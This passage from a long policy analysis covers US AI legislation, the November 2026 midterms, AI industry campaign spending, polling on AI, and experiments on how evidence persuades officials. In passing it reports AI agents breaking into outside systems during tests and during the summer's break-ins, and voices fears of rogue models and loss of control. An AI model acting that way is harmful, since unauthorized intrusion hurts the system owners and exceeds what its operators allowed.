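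The standard for judging safety is also open to dispute. Under it, a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Regulators also weigh benefits against risks for medicines, but they have data from clinical trials. If a developer expects its model to cure major diseases, an inspector would need a credible estimate of a very uncertain danger to weigh against that benefit.

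The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a power that Biden never had. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days, and could renew the suspension only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the suspension. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. These rules would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June, when it received a secret letter, though Lutnick might have argued that export controls were a separate matter.

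The plan only partly fits the White House framework, because it would give Trump the national standard he wanted but through an official with the power to write rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Cruz, Blackburn, Sanders and the June 2025 hearing

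Cruz wants fewer state and federal rules on AI. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or change federal regulations for two years at a time. The White House framework also recommends "regulatory sandboxes". Sandboxes make most sense for a product that an old rule blocks by accident, such as a medical device that nobody foresaw. They do little about misalignment, because hardly any federal rules that could be waived address it.

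Blackburn supports a national law but wants more in it than Cruz does. In March 2026, two days before the White House published its framework, she published a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her draft covers consumer safety, children, copyright and the liability of online platforms, according to MultiState. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it broadly matched the framework's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230. Blackburn would repeal Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. A source involved in Tennessee's bill told Mitchell that the White House had "sabotaged" its own negotiations with Blackburn and Hawley by interfering in their home states.

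Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, has concentrated on work and inequality. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In December he called for a halt to building new data centres. He has also warned that people might lose control of AI smarter than they are. A halt would slow AI, and politicians might support it because they fear unemployment, electricity bills or rogue models, so their support is little evidence of which they fear.

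Members of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party discussed superintelligence at a hearing on 25 June 2025, six days before the Senate's moratorium vote. The witnesses included Jack Clark of Anthropic. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require that artificial general intelligence be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system and leave the whole world to deal with it. If that is possible, Americans would have reason to fear an accident in China as well as a Chinese victory in the AI race.

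### After the September 2026 warnings

The resignations and calls for a slowdown in September 2026 made more members willing to talk about regulation. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported a "broader willingness" to regulate but no quick path to a law. By then, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

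Members of Congress had plenty of proposals, but they disagreed about state laws, and an election was near. Congress has found it easier to act on narrower harms. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, against sexual deepfakes, in 2025. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of such images sue, according to Steptoe (2026). Both measures address harms with identifiable victims, and neither threatens a large company's main business. A bill on misalignment would impose costs on a favoured industry to prevent something that most voters have never seen.

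### Divisions within the parties, and who changed position

The parties disagree about preemption. House Democrats, for example, quickly rejected the June draft. But the sharper division over whether frontier models need oversight is among Republicans. Cruz and the White House have opposed the kind of rules that Hawley, Storer and Fiefia proposed. Bloomberg Government reported that in Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis promoted AI restrictions while the Republican speaker of the state House preferred to wait for federal action. Democrats are divided too. Trahan was willing to give up some state laws for a federal one, but many of her colleagues were not.

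Few of these politicians have clearly changed their minds about AI itself. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023. Blackburn reversed herself on the moratorium within days, but she argued throughout that Congress should protect children and consumers before it overrides the states, and her 2026 draft is consistent with that. Greene reversed her position after reading a bill she had already voted for. Yager changed his bill in the opposite direction after a phone call, but nothing he said in public suggests he had stopped worrying about frontier models.

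In 2025 Obernolte supported the moratorium, which would have blocked state AI laws without any federal safety rules to replace them. In July 2026 he sponsored a bill that would let a cabinet secretary shut down a dangerous model. He would probably call this consistent, because he had defended the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to write a national standard. But the standard he proposed was much tougher than anything the White House had asked for. He introduced the bill a week before Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins, so they cannot have been the reason.

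## Public opinion, campaign money and the November 2026 elections

By autumn 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control. Voter opposition therefore does not explain why some members of Congress put off regulating frontier models. But very few voters named AI as the issue that would decide their vote.

### What the polls found

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

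The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China. Competition with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, is therefore one of the goals that matter least to the public.

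Similar shares of both parties wanted human control, but that goal is easy to support when respondents aren't asked what they would give up for it. The phrase is also vague, so a person who wants a soldier to approve every drone strike and a person who fears rogue superintelligence could give the same answer.

A Quinnipiac poll that month asked about something closer to the danger Trump had called a hoax, and found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites the poll and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views. Their agreement is reassuring because the wording of a single question can easily sway answers.

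Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval and 67% disapproval, but the Democrats did not benefit much. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

### Why concern did not become votes

People can tell a pollster that AI frightens them without weighing it against other issues, but in an election they have to weigh all their concerns in a single choice, so someone who worries about human extinction can still vote based on gasoline prices.

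*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected the evidence a few days before the vote. When a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name the most important issue for their vote in their own words, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. These shares are tiny, but AI still ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and above crime and gun policy in a separate Times/Siena poll of battleground states. At the previous election, AI had affected almost nobody's vote.

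Campaigns treated the issue as more important than that. The committee that works to elect House Democrats mentioned AI and data centres in its public notes guiding friendly outside groups in almost half of the key battleground races. It focused on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data centre developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among topics in Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the government's testing institute, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

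Hashim and colleagues quote an X post by Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favours AI safety rules. Carson wrote that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet the people who care most about them can swing an election. This is true of close races, but half a percent of voters can't decide a contest that one side wins by four points, so AI would have had to affect the result mostly through larger worries, such as jobs, corruption and electricity bills.

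### Two networks of campaign groups

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the election through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but cannot coordinate with them. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm named after them, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, who signed the September accord for OpenAI, gave another $25 million with his wife, Anna. The network's Think Big arm supports Democratic candidates, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans.

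Carson's network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related group, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be spent on elections, but funding a group's other work can make it easier for the group to raise campaign money.

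Officials who suspect regulatory capture can point to Anthropic, a leading developer that was paying to promote rules for its own industry. Vance's version of the argument, that big incumbents want regulation to hold back smaller rivals, fits the spending less well, because OpenAI is at least as much of an incumbent and its president was paying for the opposite campaign.

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share Leading the Future's views.

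Most of this spending then stopped. By late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

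The advertisements often avoided AI, the subject their donors cared about. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Wins in such races are therefore not evidence of what voters think about AI.

### The result, and AI's part in it

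Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published two weeks later by the law firm WilmerHale, counts 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas, their first there since 1932.

Among candidates in competitive general election races, the AI industry spent the most on one who lost. American Mission and a group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

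Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that industry groups had fallen flat while safety groups "won big", and that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered. The results in Sataua's list of the most competitive races are more mixed. The list includes a Florida House race in which Think Big backed the Democratic winner, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on the loser, as well as a Montana race that American Mission's candidate lost. Public First backed a winner in Nebraska, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, but it had earlier spent $15 million on Bores, who lost.

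Stan points out that most Republicans backed by either side lost. Democrats won almost everywhere, so a group's results depended more on its candidates' party than on its position on AI. Win rates are also misleading because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, super PACs spend small sums on many candidates who are certain to win, then advertise the high success rate. The cryptocurrency industry's main group won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

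Commentators disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the Democratic wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger over data centres had contributed to Democratic victories. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted AI, data centres and the technology industry's billionaires among the biggest losers. WilmerHale called AI "a newly prominent issue" and one of many factors. Hashim thought AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

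Hashim's judgement fits the evidence best. In the exit polls cited in Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), 57% of voters thought AI would do more harm than good. But three-quarters said the economy was in bad shape, and about nine in ten called corruption a major factor in their vote, so Democrats would probably have won easily even if nobody had mentioned AI.

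The ballot measures are the exception, because voters decided a single question separately from their choice of party. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, and 76% said in exit polls that they did not want one near their homes. This is strong evidence that people oppose local data centres, but not evidence of their views on misalignment. A data centre can raise a town's electricity bills even if the models inside it behave perfectly, and a ban in one Ohio town does not make those models safer.

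### Did the election produce the September accord?

Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote, so electoral pressure is an obvious explanation. Democrats were already attacking him over AI, and most people disapproved of his handling of it. A public ceremony with six famous executives let him show that he was doing something, while placing almost no burden on the companies.

The AP-NORC poll cannot have prompted him, since its interviews ended the day before the signing and its results came out on 8 October. This doesn't rule out electoral pressure, because people held these opinions before the poll was published and parties do their own polling.

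Trump's message that day is harder to explain, because he refused to back calls for guardrails when a clear majority of the public thought AI was moving too fast. If he had mainly been trying to please those voters, he would have talked about restraint. He may also have been trying to please donors and investors, or just saying what he thought.

The accord also had other plausible causes. The companies made their promise about hacking in response to the summer's break-ins, not to complaints about electricity bills. Senior officials had reportedly been meeting almost daily for months to plan guardrails, and the White House had begun work on testing in the spring, after Mythos. Executives at several of the companies had asked for regulation or a slower pace, and the others could see that a voluntary promise was better for them than a law.

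On 3 December, a month after the 3 November election, the White House set deadlines for the accord's first steps. This suggests that the accord had some purpose beyond winning votes, since Trump would otherwise have had little reason to continue with it. The evidence is imperfect, though, because he was by then under a different political pressure, from an incoming Democratic Congress that would be able to investigate him.

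The election therefore explains the date and the ceremony better than it explains what the companies promised. Politicians rarely admit to acting for votes, so Trump's own account is weak evidence. Emails between White House staff and the companies from that September would be better. Democrats may ask for them, but the Justice Department has already argued in a memo that some presidential communications with private parties can be kept from Congress, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026).

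### What the new Congress can do

Once Democrats take control on 3 January 2027, their committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over records). The Senate can also reject Trump's nominees. None of this needs the president's signature. On election night Robert Garcia, who is due to lead the House Oversight Committee, issued a two-word statement: "Lawyer up." Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, had already promised to bring AI chief executives before Congress.

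WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how CAISSI's mission has changed since its two renamings, what evaluations it now does and whether staff changes have affected its independence. It also expects questions about how companies test their models before release, and advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

That advice shows how Congress could give the accord some force without passing a law. Lying to a congressional inquiry about a broken voluntary promise can be a crime, even though breaking the promise is not. A committee could ask Zuckerberg under oath whether Meta's auditor was allowed to examine everything it needed to. It could also ask OpenAI why its managers overrode staff's security concerns before the summer's break-in.

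Subpoenas are slow to produce results. Morrison Foerster notes that they are difficult to enforce and that most disputes end in a negotiated compromise. Committees also have limited time, and in November lawmakers were giving much of their attention to Nvidia, which had brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive after Trump pushed its board to do so. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and Lutnick's department. Several Republicans also demanded answers. The dispute is about chip exports, China and possible corruption, so Congress could spend months investigating AI without asking whether models do what their developers intend.

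Legislation is harder because Trump can veto it, and on election night he posted "VETO". Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which opponents can use to delay a vote indefinitely. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if everybody votes and every Democrat agrees. Democrats have disagreed about AI bills before, especially over how much state law to give up.

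Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who led him to defeat, and because AI companies are toning down their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. But Morrison Foerster calls comprehensive AI legislation unlikely and expects Congress to rely on hearings. Both could be right if Congress passes a narrow law on frontier models and leaves copyright, chatbots and jobs for later.

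Hashim's timetable looks too fast for a Congress that will spend its first weeks organising committees, and his reasons for expecting a signature are mostly guesses about Trump's mood. A better route might be to put frontier rules into a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption in 2025. Trump might still veto it. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him with votes from both parties.

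## What experiments and surveys show about changing officials' minds

Democrats would have to win over dozens of Republicans to pass an AI law over Trump's veto. Political scientists and economists have run experiments on serving mayors, councillors and state legislators to test what changes their positions. Few of these experiments are about AI, and most are about topics such as tax reminders, schools and veterans' benefits.

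Experiments can show what caused a change in officials' behavior more clearly than the events of 2026 can. Officials began planning to test new models soon after they learned about Mythos, but nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. An experimenter can give information to randomly chosen officials and compare them with officials who did not get it. If the two groups then behave differently, the information is probably the reason.

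### Research findings as evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the largest of these experiments, on 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited about half of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter described studies in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a printed summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters. About 32% of the comparison group did. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

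That is a large effect for 45 minutes of a mayor's time, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so every 100 invitations led to about four more municipalities sending letters. The estimate has a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 5.3 points, so the true effect on those who attended could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

The mayors had good reasons to act on what they heard. They wanted more revenue, the letters cost little, and the policy was not politically sensitive. Hjort and colleagues chose this policy partly for those reasons. They acknowledge that some mayors may have acted because they learned that such letters existed, rather than because of the evidence that they work.

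In a separate experiment, the same researchers measured beliefs directly. They asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, and then offered them the results of real studies. On average, officials who saw a result moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, though less than the difference in size justified. The researchers looked for signs that officials were more willing to accept results that confirmed their existing views, and found none.

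Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found less even-handed reasoning. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a programme of cash payments or school meals would raise school enrolment, and said how sure they were. Vivalt and Coville then showed them hypothetical study results, randomly chosen to be better or worse than each person had expected.

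Participants changed their views more after good results than after bad ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring a new result and 1 means adopting it completely, the difference was about 0.17. When Vivalt and Coville excluded answers outside the scale, the difference fell below 0.1 and could have been due to chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six new studies, a typical participant would think a programme was about 9% more effective than a perfect statistical reasoner with the same starting views would. The participant would also be too confident, with a range of likely values 31% narrower than the reasoner's.

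Officials who have promised an AI boom want it to happen, just as people who run aid programmes want them to work. If they have the same habits, these officials will find a report of rapid growth more convincing than a report of misbehaving models. Neglecting precision can produce too much alarm as well as too little. For example, an official might remember METR's main estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up but forget how uncertain it was. Vivalt and Coville's participants responded slightly better to precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a margin of error.

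### When the evidence contradicts an official's politics

Brazilian officials read the evidence fairly even when it surprised them, but Danish councillors often did not. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019) surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the country's total. In one experiment, each councillor saw a table of invented parent satisfaction figures for two schools and had to say which school performed better. One school had 47 satisfied parents and 9 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 107 and 32. The first did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but a careless reader might pick the second because it had more satisfied parents.

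When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no clear difference. The researchers told other councillors that one school was public and the other private, an issue that strongly divides Danish politicians. In this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84–98% of councillors read the table correctly when it supported their views on public services, but only 38–61% did when it contradicted strongly held views.

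Giving councillors more evidence did not close the gap between those who favoured private services and those who favoured public ones. In a third experiment, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five lines of figures that all pointed the same way. When the private provider was ahead, the gap in how well the two groups read the figures grew from 28 points with one line to 50 points with five, because those who liked the result improved and those who disliked it hardly changed. When the public provider was ahead, the widening was too uncertain to rely on.

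The researchers gave a similar survey to 1,006 members of the Danish public and found about as much bias, so experience in politics did not protect the councillors. That experience may even make them harder to correct. *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, by Christensen and Moynihan, found that politicians resisted attempts to reduce this bias more than the public did. When politicians had to justify their answers, they relied even more on their prior attitudes.

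The results in Brazil and Denmark probably differ because the subjects did. Brazilian mayors do not belong to a party because of its view on programmes for small children, so a surprising study does not threaten their party loyalty. Many Danish politicians, by contrast, have argued in public for years about private companies and public services. The Danish councillors may instead have drawn on what they already knew about public and private schools, which can be reasonable. But the researchers had asked them to judge only from the table, and this explanation does not fit the third experiment well.

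AI can resemble either subject, depending on how people present it. Both American parties oppose criminals breaking into hospital computers, and officials of both parties accepted evidence about hacking. But "AI safety" had become a partisan phrase by March 2025, when NIST told outside scientists to delete it from their objectives. An official may read the same figures on how often AI agents break into other systems differently under the heading "AI safety" than under "network security", much as the Danish councillors did when researchers added the word "private". No experiment has tested this with federal officials, but one would be easy to run.

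### Briefings and the people who give them

Legislators learn about bills more often from people than from tables of data. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested in-person briefings in an American state legislature, working with a staff member of its Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. The staffer met privately with 76 representatives and briefed each on four of 16 veterans' bills, chosen at random. He explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law, and made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of them.

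Representatives cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a relative increase of more than 60%. If the staffer had briefed all 76 representatives on a bill, it would have gained about four cosponsors.

The briefings worked mainly on representatives who were already inclined to support the bill. Zelizer judged this by how often they had cosponsored the sponsor's other proposals. The briefings made almost no difference to representatives who had little in common with the sponsor. Zelizer says this is likely because people trust information more when it comes from someone who shares their aims, and because a small push is enough only for those already close to a decision.

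One bill contained a serious drafting error at the time of the briefings. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but representatives who had been briefed on the bill were still 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill after the experiment, so the result is weak evidence that representatives were listening to what the staffer told them and not just doing him a favour.

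A year later, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer returned to the same legislature to test whether it mattered who briefed legislators (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The caucus staffer briefed some legislators, and a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave the same information to others. Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills the staffer explained, 13.5% of those the campaigner explained, and 16.3% of those neither explained.

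These figures exaggerate the staffer's advantage, because by chance he had more of the popular bills. After adjustment for that, his effect was 4.0 points (standard error 3.1) and the campaigner's was minus 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). Either effect could easily be zero, and the gap between them could also be due to chance. Camp and colleagues suggest that neutral staff have more credibility than advocates. This is plausible and fits the earlier experiment, but their own data do not establish it.

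Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a north-eastern state, each covering about 200 legislators. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked for a supportive tweet. The research made no detectable difference in any of the experiments. Very few legislators tweeted in any group, so the experiments mostly show that legislators can easily ignore a lobbyist's email. In an experiment by Grose and others, which Camp and colleagues cite, lobbyists did change legislators' public positions, but only when they took a legislator's staff member to dinner instead of meeting at the capitol.

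An AI company's policy staff are like the college lobbyists, but they also have to contend with senior officials having accused one company of fear-mongering. The government's testers at CAISSI, or a committee's own staff, are more like the caucus staffer. That is a reason to expect them to be more persuasive with the same facts, as long as legislators still see them as neutral. A Democratic committee may not see CAISSI's staff as neutral if they report informally to the White House.

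Persuading one legislator can also affect others. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) draws on two experiments to argue that legislators take cues from their colleagues. Comparing legislators who received a briefing with those who did not therefore misses part of the briefing's effect. Obernolte's sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act may matter more than one vote because it gives other Republicans a colleague to follow. Cues can also work against a bill, as when Ken Yager told a Tennessee committee that he was cutting the rules on frontier models after a call from the White House.

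### What constituents think

Politicians depend on voters, so telling politicians what voters want might work better than telling them what researchers have found. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports a test of the first approach in New Mexico in 2008. When the governor called a special summer session to consider spending proposals, the researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about them and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

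Coppock (2015) reanalysed the experiment in *Information Spillovers* and found signs that legislators had shared the information with one another. If so, some of the comparison group had also received it, which would have hidden part of the effect. Coppock estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported.

Later work was much less encouraging. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion and misperceived it as a result. Kalla and Ethan Porter, who published the research in 2021, had offered 2,346 legislators an online dashboard showing their constituents' opinions on various policies. Despite repeated invitations, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating those opinions.

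The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. In New Mexico, each legislator received a few survey results about a decision that was days or weeks away, on proposals too new for most of them to know what voters thought. The dashboard covered a range of established national issues, on which legislators usually have a position and a firm idea of what voters want. Legislators also had to look up the dashboard's information themselves. Finally, Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured knowledge. A legislator can vote with the district after seeing one striking number and then forget it months later.

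None of this explains why even the legislators who opened the dashboard learned nothing from it. They may have only glanced at it, or not believed it. The New Mexico result also comes from one session of one small legislature, and a finding this striking would be more convincing if researchers had repeated it elsewhere.

Legislators already tend to vote with majority opinion. Matsusaka (2025) found that they did so 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't show that they were responding to public opinion, since politicians and the people who elect them often agree anyway.

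For AI, the closest equivalent to the New Mexico experiment would be a poll of each district just before a vote on a particular bill, such as one requiring outside inspectors. The national polls of autumn 2026 are more like Kalla and Porter's dashboard. They measured a general wish for human control of AI when no vote was approaching, and a legislator could share that wish and still oppose any given bill. The New Mexico experiment suggests that a local poll could change votes, mainly among undecided legislators. It would probably do less to convince them that misalignment is real, because a poll is evidence about voters, not about AI models.

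### Research on officials and AI

Only a small part of this research deals with AI, and little of it measures views on misalignment. In May 2025, ControlAI, a British campaign group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, reported that its staff had briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland over about six months. Most of these lawmakers had known little about the subject, and about a third backed the group's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

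ControlAI had no comparison group, so its success rate can't show how many lawmakers its briefings persuaded. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who did not reply. Some may already have been worried and only needed to be asked to sign. Zelizer's briefings worked best on people who were already favourable, which suggests this is likely. A better test would be to invite a random half of a list of lawmakers and count the supporters in both halves a few months later.

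The account is still useful evidence that politicians will listen, since lawmakers from several parties supported a statement about extinction risk despite some danger of ridicule. But British backbenchers do not face a president who calls the idea a hoax, and Britain has few frontier AI companies to lose.

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. Their *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that most supported government oversight and many felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. Democrats favoured regulation more consistently than Republicans, but Republican support rose to a majority by the second survey.

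That change suggests that party loyalty alone does not determine officials' views. ChatGPT's release is an obvious explanation, but the researchers could not test it because they had no unaffected group for comparison. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and loss of control was not their main worry. The surveys also predate Trump's return to office, and Republican county officials who favoured regulation in 2023 might answer differently after a Republican president campaigned against it.

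In an experiment on how to interest legislators in AI, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators, varying the content of the messages. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that legislators were more likely to engage with a message that told a story or offered expert information than with one that only introduced the think tank. Stories did at least as well as expert information, even though AI is a technical subject.

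Engagement here meant actions such as clicking on a link, which don't show that anyone changed their mind. The finding fits Vance's worry about *AI 2027*, which presents a technical forecast as a story, but one example is weak evidence. A story that attracts an official's attention can also make the danger easier to dismiss as fiction, as Vance later did with Skynet.

These studies did not include the people whose views matter most here. No experiment has randomly assigned White House advisers or cabinet secretaries to receive evidence of misalignment, and such an experiment is hard to imagine. Vivalt and Coville argue that mid-level officials are worth studying because their superiors often have no time to read research and rely on them for briefings. If that holds for AI, the staff who write Clayton's briefing papers may be easier to reach and study than Clayton himself.

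### Two officials read the same incident report

Evidence that persuades one official can have almost no effect on another because the second distrusts AI companies.

Suppose an AI company reports that one of its agents broke into an outsider's system during a test, and two officials read the report. Before reading it, each thought there was a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that frontier agents do this often enough to need outside inspection.

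The first official trusts the company. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it would publish such a report if the problem were common, and a 20% chance if it were rare. The report is four times as likely if the problem is common, so under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she should multiply her odds by four. This brings them to 4 to 4, or a 50% chance that the problem is common.

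The second official suspects that the company wants regulation to burden its rivals. He agrees that there is an 80% chance it would publish the report if the problem were common, but he thinks there is a 64% chance it would find some incident to publicise even if the problem were rare. By his estimates, the report is only 1.25 times as likely if the problem is common than if it is rare. His odds rise to 1.25 to 4, a probability of about 24%.

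The table shows what happens if a second report comes from the same company, and if it comes instead from a government tester whom both officials trust as much as the first official trusts the company.

| | Official who trusts the company | Official who distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 20% | 20% |
| After one company report | 50% | 24% |
| After a second company report | 80% | 28% |
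| After one company report and one from the tester | 80% | 56% |

After two company reports, the officials are 52 points apart, although they started with the same belief, read the same documents and did the arithmetic correctly. The sceptical official would need seven such reports to pass 50%, assuming he treats each one as independent evidence. If he thinks the same commercial motive lies behind all of them, the later reports will move him even less. A single report from a tester he trusts takes him from 24% to 56%.

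Bayes' theorem does not settle which official is right, because it does not specify what people should believe at the start or how they should interpret evidence (Bullock 2007). An official who accuses a colleague of ignoring the facts may disagree with that colleague about who can be trusted to report them.

An official's starting belief also matters. If an official trusts the company completely but starts at 1% instead of 20%, the first report raises their estimate to only about 4%. Such an official can take the report seriously and still see no reason to act. This is one reason a break-in that alarmed people who were already worried could leave others almost unmoved.

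The same arithmetic helps explain why a sceptic should give more weight to Meta's confirmation of a break-in than to Anthropic's. It also helps explain why officials accepted the evidence from Mythos, which their own engineers could check.

Real officials don't calculate like this, and the Danish councillors made mistakes reading a table of four numbers. But the calculation shows that large disagreements can survive even among officials who make no mistakes.

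### From reminder letters to misalignment

The mayors in Brazil could adopt reminder letters for little more than the price of postage. Some measures against misalignment are almost as cheap, such as checking that a hacking test has no internet connection before it starts. A few dozen more experts at CAISI would cost millions of dollars, a tiny share of the federal budget. Evidence has a fair chance of winning support for steps like these because officials can accept them without giving up anything important. A slowdown in AI development would put investment at risk and might help China, and none of the experiments tested whether evidence can persuade politicians to accept drawbacks that large.

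The Brazilian presenter also had an easier subject to explain, because several studies pointed in the same direction and the outcome was a sum of money. Experts disagree about whether people might lose control of AI, so officials who would prefer not to act can choose an expert who agrees with them. The Danish experiments suggest that officials would often do this, since many councillors avoided an unwelcome conclusion even when only one answer was correct.

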